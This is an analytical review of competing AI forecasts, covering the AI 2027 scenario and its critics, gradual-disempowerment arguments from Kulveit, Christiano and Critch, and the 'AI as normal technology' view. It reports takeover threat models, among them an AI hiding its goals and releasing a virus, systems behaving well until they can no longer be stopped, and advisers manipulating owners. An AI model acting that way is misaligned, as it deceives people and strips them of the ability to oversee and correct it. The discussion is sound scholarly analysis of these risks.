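The story depends most on AI speeding up AI research, and companies now publish figures on this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. In *Research acceleration*, also from September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

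Neither figure is a multiplier. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of research time and now took none, research would go

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx 1.35$$

times as fast. Help with the other 74 percent would raise that number, and time spent checking Claude's work would lower it. The story has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027, so Anthropic's figure is compatible with a world somewhat behind schedule but can't establish how far behind.

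An intelligence explosion also requires AI to speed up research faster than research gets harder. Cunningham and others have found that the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining. This is consistent with the companies' claims, because AI could lead a quarter of the work while progress still depended on spending ever more on computers. When Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on staff work, the model could run an experiment but mistook the effect of its own faulty setting for a discovery. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected this kind of gap, since they think running experiments is easier to automate than choosing and interpreting them.

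The people running the companies are uncertain too. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and the start-up Thinking Machines signed a letter about automated AI research. They wrote that it was "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). They also asked for ways to slow such research deliberately; none exist yet. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* assumes that neither governments nor companies will slow AI down, so its dates would no longer apply if the signatories got what they wanted.

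### The critique of the timelines model

The most detailed technical criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal. One version of the model made each doubling of the time horizon take 10 percent less time than the doubling before. If the first takes $d$ months, infinitely many doublings take only

$$d\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=10d$$

months. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever it was at the start.

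The starting point therefore hardly affects the forecast. If AI needs a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, this version of the model gets there in 35 months from a horizon of one hour and in about 40 months from one minute. With a constant doubling time, starting from one minute instead of one hour would add more than two years. The forecast thus depends more on the shape of the model's curve than on the data. Titotal also objected that a graph published with the story did not show what the model produced.

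The AI Futures Project accepted much of this. They corrected the graph, blaming a mistake in generating the curve, and by July 2025 their changes to the model had moved its median a year and a half later. *Timelines Forecast* gained an analysis of how much the accelerating curve matters. They still think the horizon may grow faster than exponentially. One reasonable argument for this is that someone who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year one. The replacement model has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, so readers can see the assumption and change it, but there are still few measurements of very long tasks to help them choose a value.

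### Would the defenders stand still?

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted fast AI progress for the sake of argument but argued that AI 2027 underestimates how well people could defend themselves. In the first ending, AI has cured most diseases by 2029, yet a released virus kills nearly everyone a year later. Buterin argued that a world with such medicine would also have better air filters, constant testing for new pathogens and rapid treatments. Software could become much harder to hack, and people could have their own AI assistants to warn them of manipulation. He therefore preferred to spread defensive technology widely and distrusted plans that rely on keeping one company or country ahead.

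Buterin is right that the story gives the attacker 2030 technology and says little about what the victims have. However, the attacking AI also designs the medicine, the weapons and the computer security, and by then most governments support it. People would have less reason to trust an air filter if the attacker supplied it. AI 2027 also says that by 2029 everyone knows the machines could overpower humanity, so the takeover doesn't depend on a virus. Buterin's defences would need to be controlled by people, or by other AI systems that are nearly as capable as the attacker and don't side with it.

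Whether such systems would exist depends on the multiplier. If work on algorithms runs at 50 times normal speed, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary work, and everyone outside the leading company is defending with old tools. At twice normal speed, the lead equals four months, and Buterin's picture is much more plausible.

### A best guess in the form of a story

Many readers took the story as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors gave them some reason to by calling it their "best guess" and writing that their goal was "predictive accuracy", but they also said that it was only one of many possible futures. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025) called it "a detailed fictional scenario". In November 2025, the authors added a note at the top saying that they don't know when AGI will arrive. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and a colleague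 published a post correcting common misunderstandings about their dates.

The authors accept Marcus's objection that each added detail makes a story less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that vague claims are more likely to be true. He thinks working through specifics is worthwhile even when a particular one is unlikely. The authors say it made them notice questions they had missed, and they offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios. This is a good defence of writing such stories, but readers may still remember the virus and forget the interval that runs past 2100.

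The scenario may also have influenced the events it predicts. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). In July 2026, the group that published the scenario released a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopted that plan, the scenario's original dates would turn out wrong partly because people had believed them.

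### Early accuracy and later steps

Kokotajlo's record gives some reason to take him seriously. In an August 2021 scenario, he foresaw export controls on chips, training runs costing $100 million and AI that reasons step by step in text, though he also got many things wrong. *AI 2027* got the direction of 2025 roughly right but overestimated the pace. Both scenarios have been tested mostly on trends that were already under way.

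How far this supports the later chapters depends on whether rival accounts predicted the same early events. Let $X$ be the view that automated research sets off an explosion, $S$ the view that slow experiments keep progress steady, and $E$ the rapid improvement in coding that has occurred. Then

$$\frac{P(X\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(X)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid X)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

Someone who first thought the two views equally likely, and gave $E$ a 60 percent chance under $X$ and a 50 percent chance under $S$, should give $X$ about 55 percent after seeing $E$. Excellent coding tools are weak evidence for choosing between the views, because sceptics who regard AI as a normal technology can expect them too. The slow pace of 2025 is also weak evidence against the takeoff, because a superhuman coder that arrived in 2029 could set off the same chain of events.

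Measurements of research speed would be a better test of the scenario's takeoff. If AI led most of the work at Anthropic but algorithms improved only slightly faster, the scenario's multipliers for research progress would be too high. If progress sped up about as much as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, the takeoff would be much more credible. The claim that Agent-4 has hidden goals would still need separate evidence from tests of real systems, and the decisions of presidents and committees would remain guesses.

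## Scenarios in which humans lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI deceived or attacked anyone. Companies, governments and individuals would hand work to AI because it was better or cheaper. Each choice might be sensible, but together they could leave people unable to influence what happens to them. In one ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, people lose control to an AI that hides its goals.

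### Why societies serve people

People steer economies, states and cultures deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems also serve people, less visibly, because the systems cannot run without human participation. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for work is about 60 percent. A café, for example, depends on customers with money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work.

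States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That gave rulers a reason to build schools and sometimes to extend the vote. Even a dictator has to keep his police loyal. Ideas have needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out when their community failed.

If AI can do all of this work, these reasons to look after people disappear. Deliberate control weakens too, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers. Firms and countries that refuse to hand over decisions may fall behind those that do. Some of the change could come before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to replace radiologists, fewer of them will train as radiologists, and hospitals will need the AI sooner.

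Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say in how the economy or the state develops. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but little influence in the countries around them. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get food or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy.

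### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government spends \$10,000 to train a nurse, which raises her pay by \$4,000 a year. If it taxes the increase at 30 percent, it recovers the cost in a little over eight years. Once AI does most nursing, the same training might raise her pay by only \$400 a year, and recovering the cost would take 83 years. The government might still pay for the training because voters like it, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

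Nobody has to become poorer at first, because the government can tax the profits of AI companies and pay everyone an allowance. But citizens then depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people have protected themselves from the economy by relying more on the government.

In one scenario, a few AI companies have become the main taxpayers, so ministers worry more about a threat to move a data centre abroad than about a strike by nurses. AI also does much of the work of the police and the tax office, so fewer officials are left who could refuse an order.

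The change then reaches culture, as people get much of their news and political advice from the same companies' AI assistants. An assistant could truthfully tell voters that a higher tax on AI would drive data centres away and cut their allowance. If voters reject the tax, the companies have more money for lobbying and advertising before the next vote. Losing influence over the economy therefore makes it harder for people to correct the state, and a change in what voters believe makes it harder to correct either the state or the economy.

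A country that imports its AI might not be able to tax the profits from it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that owns its automation and one that imports it. The first can tax the profits through progressive and wealth taxes. In the second, much of the income goes to foreign owners, who aren't subject to a wealth tax on residents.

### The comparison with oil

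Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state that earns its money from AI to one that lives on oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals often do worse for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with oil money gains little from educating its people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

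But oil revenue alone doesn't determine how a government treats people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over \$8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers feared a revolt. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the oil comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive, but it lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's health record.

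Norway is the best example for those who think that voters and law can preserve people's influence. Its oil fund is worth more than \$300,000 per citizen, and its government still answers to them. Drago and Laine accept the example but point out that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. They doubt that fear of revolt would protect people elsewhere, because a government with advanced AI could detect and defeat most uprisings. Norway is also only a partial test, because it gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and people still do the work of its army and ministries.

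The comparison also fails in a way that may help people, because an oil field has one owner while many companies can build competing AI systems. Competition could lower the price of AI and pass most of the gains to customers. It would also leave the government with less profit to tax, so people without wages would have cheap services but might have no allowance to pay the rent.

### Christiano's slow failure

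AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was good.

AI would make people far better at reaching goals they can measure, but would help less with other goals. A police force could cut reported crime by preventing crime, or by discouraging complaints and hiding its own failures. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct, and their attempts to do so would themselves rely on AI that pursues some simple target.

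Christiano's scenario also bears on the objection that people who own the AI would keep their power without working. He distinguishes wealth on paper from control over resources. In his scenario, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers eventually manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. The scenario could also end suddenly if some AI systems sought influence for themselves and behaved well only until people could no longer stop them.

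In 2025, Beren Millidge answered the same objection with a historical example. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders in today's AI companies could likewise lose power to the owners of something that doesn't exist yet. Kulveit has also argued, against economists, that ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it. Most people also own very little.

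### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives a different account of how people could lose control. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front.

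In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People get cheap goods, so they have trouble proving harm in court. By the time they agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

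Critch then changes the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He attributes this to competitive pressure, which rewards whoever produces faster. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says the explanation lies more in the structure of the market, including monopolies, unions and regulation, than in any particular firm's decisions. If he is right, shutting down one badly behaved company would achieve little. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that people would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to human extinction.

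Other researchers asked why this would happen if each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted. A company can produce as efficiently as its rivals and still pay its owners. Suppose two automated companies each earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays out 1 percent of its assets a year to support people and grows by 19 percent. After 50 years, the generous company is still

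$$\left(\frac{1.19}{1.20}\right)^{50}\approx 0.66$$

or about two thirds as large as its rival. If supporting people took 10 percent of its assets a year, it would be about 1 percent as large. Competition therefore squeezes people out only if they are expensive to support compared with what the machines earn, or if a small disadvantage is decisive early on, as Critch thinks it could be.

Critch replied that a company might drift away from its owners' wishes one instruction at a time. At first, an automated chief executive consults the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to consult it less. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but none wants to do it alone.

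This is a good answer to people who expect loyal AI assistants to prevent the problem by warning about it, because a warning helps only those who can act on it. But assistants that can run companies could presumably also help boards or governments negotiate an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests at the speed of the systems around them. Whether loyal assistants are enough therefore depends partly on whether cooperation improves as fast as competition.

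### Would people push back?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences finds the scenario too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that its feedback loops only ever make things worse and that it leaves out the conflict, including organised opposition, that would probably accompany such a change. Expectations about AI could also cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". A bank can fail in a similar way, when customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money.

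*Gradual Disempowerment* says little about who would fight whom, as Jedlička points out, but it does discuss strikes, protests and regulation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these weaken as people become less necessary. They propose taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight, while warning that a country adopting such limits alone may lose out to others. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

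A toy calculation shows what is at stake. Let $d$ be the share of their influence that people have lost. Each year, competition takes away a further amount $p$, and people win back some of what they have lost. If they had all their influence, they could recover 40 percent of a loss in a year, but their ability to do so shrinks along with their influence:

$$d_{t+1}=d_t+p-0.4\,(1-d_t)\,d_t$$

The recovery term peaks at 0.1, when people have lost half their influence. The loss levels off if $p$ is below 0.1, but continues until people have no influence left if $p$ is higher.

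| Year | Influence lost if $p$ is 0.09 | Influence lost if $p$ is 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 11% |
| 5 | 24% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 51% |
| 30 | 34% | 63% |
| 40 | 34% | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that both sides can be right about the mechanisms and still expect opposite outcomes. Jedlička could point to real resistance in either column. The two societies look much alike for the first few years, when people would find it easiest to act. Signs of resistance, such as the July 2026 letter in which leaders of AI companies asked for ways to slow automated research, don't show whether the resistance is strong enough.

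### How would anyone know?

Nobody can do this calculation with real data because there is no agreed way to measure $d$. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the labour share, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of laws. All of these are ambiguous. For example, voters could still tax the owners of AI and decide how to spend the money in a country where labour receives 5 percent of income, while people in a dictatorship could have little influence even if labour receives 60 percent.

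Counting decisions has a similar problem. A mayor who follows an AI system's budget advice every year may have lost control of the budget, or the advice may simply be good. To tell which, an observer would need to know whether the budget would change if the mayor or her voters wanted something else. That test fails if the system shapes what they want, because then their wishes and its advice never conflict.

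*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). It treats the number as shorthand, since someone still has to judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. If a hundred people controlled every AI system, one observer might score humanity near 1 because people were in charge, and another near 0 because almost everyone else had no control.

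Other researchers have replaced influence with something easier to observe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the scenario as a chain in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs and they can no longer afford to live. That would be visible, but it leaves out a society whose members are rich and powerless. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people's abilities change as they delegate more to AI, and finds a threshold beyond which dependence becomes irreversible. It estimates the rate of loss from the decline over a period $t$:

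$$\beta=-\frac{\ln(1-\text{decline})}{t}$$

A group that lost 20 percent of its ability in a year would have a rate of about 0.22. The paper calls for randomised trials to measure such rates properly.

A person can lose an ability without losing influence, however. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to go where she wants. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They then used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to disempower people in these ways.

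The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who gives feedback may also have changed. Users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings might therefore make it worse at protecting people's independence. This is another reason to doubt that assistants would give unwelcome warnings.

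The study comes partly from Anthropic, and two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. It measures individual conversations, so it can't show whether a society is losing influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could be connected, because if people who let AI make their value judgments outcompete people who don't, more of the economy's work will reflect judgments that nobody really made. But a government could stop needing its citizens even if no assistant ever misled anyone.

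A gradual loss of human influence could be hard to notice even within a single institution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect small losses of human control until they had already given up their authority, and says that even this narrower problem lacks a formal definition. Christiano expected the same difficulty for society as a whole, where people might never agree on when things went wrong.

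It is unclear what would refute the general account, because rising incomes are consistent with relative disempowerment, falling incomes are consistent with absolute disempowerment, and elections may continue in either case. Some narrower claims, such as the comparison with oil, are easier to test. Evidence against that comparison would be governments that came to rely on AI profits but kept funding schools and changing course after elections. Evidence for it would be those governments doing so less and less, while similar governments that still relied on wages continued as before.

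Even then, nobody could be sure that the loss was permanent, meaning that people had no realistic way to regain their influence. A failed attempt to rein in AI companies might mean that people had lost the power to do it, or only that the attempt was badly organised, as many failed reforms have been. Repeated failures despite broad public support would be stronger evidence of a permanent loss, but by then it might be too late to act on it.

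## AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can understand AI and prepare for it without a theory of superintelligence. They think it is a mistake to start, as most attempts so far have, with machines that can do every task, or nearly every task, and ask what would follow. By "normal" they mean that people and organisations will decide how to use AI, and that its effects will take decades to arrive. They do not mean that AI is minor, and they compare it with electricity and the internet.

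"AI as Normal Technology" presents continued human control of AI partly as a prediction and partly as advice. Someone could doubt that people will stay in control of AI and still agree that they should try to keep control of it.

### Four stages with different speed limits

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, divides the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into four stages:

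| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A better language model | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | A coding agent | Costly errors, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Engineers learn to work with agents | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Firms write their own software instead of buying it | Reorganisation, new laws and new kinds of job |

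Products can lag far behind the methods behind them when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this has taken over two decades because it isn't safe to let a half-trained car crash millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a sepsis detection tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in testing but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its results in testing partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

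Unreliable products are also hard to adopt. An AI agent with 70 percent accuracy might handle seven of ten kinds of customer request perfectly and fail at the other three. A company could give it those seven and leave the rest to staff. But if the agent fails at random on 30 percent of all requests, someone has to check every answer. Narayanan found that the usual tests don't distinguish between these two agents. When his team measured reliability separately, they found that it had risen by only five to ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply.

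Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan expects it to take decades, as it did when factories reorganised around electric motors, and says it hasn't really started even in software. Some institutions barely adapt. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

### Intelligence and power

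Narayanan and Kapoor object to the way writers on superintelligence often place animals, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence. They argue that nobody has properly defined this scale, and that society should care instead about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today can alter the climate, while their distant ancestors, with much the same brains, could not. The difference comes from knowledge and tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool.

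The two ideas are easy to confuse. *The mistake of conflating intelligence* recounts that its author once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, and someone replied that by that definition Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses a similar definition but argues that reducing such an ability to a single number requires arbitrary choices. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in negotiation, and another scores the reverse. Which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each subject gets. But a machine that beats people at every task scores higher overall whatever the weights are. Doubts about a single scale therefore undermine loose claims that a machine is "ten times as clever", but not the idea of AI that can do everything.

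Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI working alone with people who use AI, and expect the people to keep up at most tasks. They accept that chess is an exception, because speed matters so much that a human partner can do little better than defer to the program. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and they think good human teams are already close to that limit.

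Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have become as good at it as possible. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant trained teams with modern tools, not unaided brains, and that those tools will improve along with AI. But a team that copied its AI's forecast would keep up with the AI without contributing anything, like the human partner in chess. Researchers testing the prediction would therefore have to check whether the team does better than its AI alone.

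Later evidence on persuasion partly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Skilled human persuaders were evidently not close to the limit of persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim, about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, may survive. They had already discounted tests that use donations, since people often give to charity willingly.

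### Work as supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. Much factory work has already changed in this way, from making things by hand to programming robots and checking quality.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having a person approve every action an AI takes. The reviewer would start approving everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. The paper instead recommends methods that engineers already use, such as audits, alarms, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions, and access limited to what each system needs.

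In his 2026 talk, Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. He estimates that writing the code was only about a third of the work. He expects people to spend more of their time on judgement and evaluation, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check. He compares this shift to the change from rowing boats to ships with engines, whose crews steer and navigate.

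Employment in some occupations exposed to AI supports the view of AI as a normal technology so far. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. The number of human translators has stayed about the same, although machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago. Cheaper services can create enough new demand to keep people employed.

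In all these cases, however, AI left part of the job to people. Supervision is also a task, and Narayanan and Kapoor's list of control methods includes AI systems that judge the actions of other AI systems. If machines could do every task, they could also supervise better than people. The reason to keep human supervisors would then be that people want a person in charge. Narayanan says something close to this when he calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", even if the AI has good goals. He wants laws and politics to prevent it. In Critch's story, company boards consult less and less because their rivals do the same, which suggests how hard prevention could be.

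### The case for resilience

Governments have to choose policies without knowing which view is right, and a measure that helps in one future can do harm in another. If superintelligence were close, it would make sense to let very few organisations build advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, the same restriction would concentrate power and make many products depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all. They don't think probabilities can settle the choice. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

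They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it cannot foresee. Measures such as protecting whistleblowers, funding research on risks and building early-warning systems would help in either future. For misuse, they would put most defences outside the AI model. The model lacks the information to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, but email filters and secure browsers can still stop the theft.

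"AI as Normal Technology" also cautiously favours making powerful models widely available, including through open releases, while being ready to change course. This part of its advice is weaker, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but thinks that AI's unexpected abilities in hacking and biology justify extraordinary government action. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such action restricts people before any harm has occurred and falls on companies instead of criminals. Limits on nuclear weapons worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they say rival states can match the leading models within months.

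Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal gang can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a defender such as a hospital often has to find the money, update its systems and train its staff first. The delays that make the economic forecast reassuring therefore also make resilience slower to build. Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow government for the lack of investment so far, and warn that without more investment, politicians may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

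None of this is a reason to put off laws on existing harms such as deepfakes, as Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, points out.

### Adoption by 2026

AI adoption can look fast or slow depending on how it is measured. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, so the comparison with computers doesn't show that people now adopt technology faster.

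Firms have adopted AI more slowly than consumers. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms, or a little over three if adoption followed the S-shaped curve common for new technologies. Either would be much faster than the spread of electric motors through American factories, though a firm can count as an AI user without having reorganised anything.

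McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above \$1 billion were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The four stages would predict that use rises before profit, but the same pattern would appear if the agents weren't very useful.

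Revenue is the best evidence of rapid change. OpenAI's annualised revenue was \$6 billion in 2024 and over \$20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed \$40 billion. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's above \$65 billion by the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue is only about a third of one percent of American GDP, even if every customer is assumed to be American. But the change would be hard to call gradual if that total tripled each year, because it would reach about 9 percent of GDP in three years.

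Coding has changed even faster. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. But more code doesn't mean equally more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If coding is a third of the work, as Narayanan estimates, and becomes 2.8 times as fast, total output rises to

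$$\frac{1}{\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2.8}}\approx 1.27$$

times its old level, an increase of 27 percent. The close match may be luck, since coding activity isn't the same as speed, but it supports his claim that writing code was never the main bottleneck.

### Common ground with the AI 2027 authors

In July 2025, researchers from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within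 the next decade.

None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They would all forbid current AI from controlling critical systems, and they want governments to watch for secret attempts to automate AI research.

They disagree mostly about what comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, or until about 2075. That is compatible with the latest AI Impacts date for the full automation of labour (2098), but not with the date for machines that outdo people at every task (2042).

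### The main objections

AI might speed up its own diffusion. A coding agent can connect a new model to a hospital's records, and an AI tutor can train its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the slowest steps happen outside the computer. Medical trials, for example, often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and regulators have to approve many uses. This answer is convincing for medicine but less so for office work. They say firms rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, but an AI system that attended a firm's meetings for a year might learn much of it. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start, as new factories could be designed around electricity.

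A more serious objection is that the argument may assume that AI able to do every task won't arrive soon. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case for slow effects would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In the joint statement, they accept that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Both can be true only if better methods cannot produce strong AGI by themselves, which they believe because they think such AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world. Narayanan adds that AI systems might soon build their own successors without coming close to human creativity, which is much harder to test than speed or efficiency.

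The normal view therefore depends heavily on how much real-world experience AI needs. It would probably hold for a long time if AI needed ten years of practice in each profession, but the speed limits would matter much less if AI could learn a new job from a few weeks of examples. Current systems learn some things from very few examples, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only for a limited set of tasks.

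AI also makes decisions, which earlier technologies didn't. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations test a system on small decisions before trusting it with large ones. In their example, a robot's owners would shut it down if it ignored traffic laws when asked to fetch paperclips quickly. They also cite Cruise, a self-driving company that lost its licence over safety and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo.

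That reply works best when harm is quick and easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies did not face the same pressure, because it is hard to prove how their recommendation systems affected society. A gradual loss of human influence would be at least as hard to trace. A system might also behave well in small tests and badly once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to look for it.

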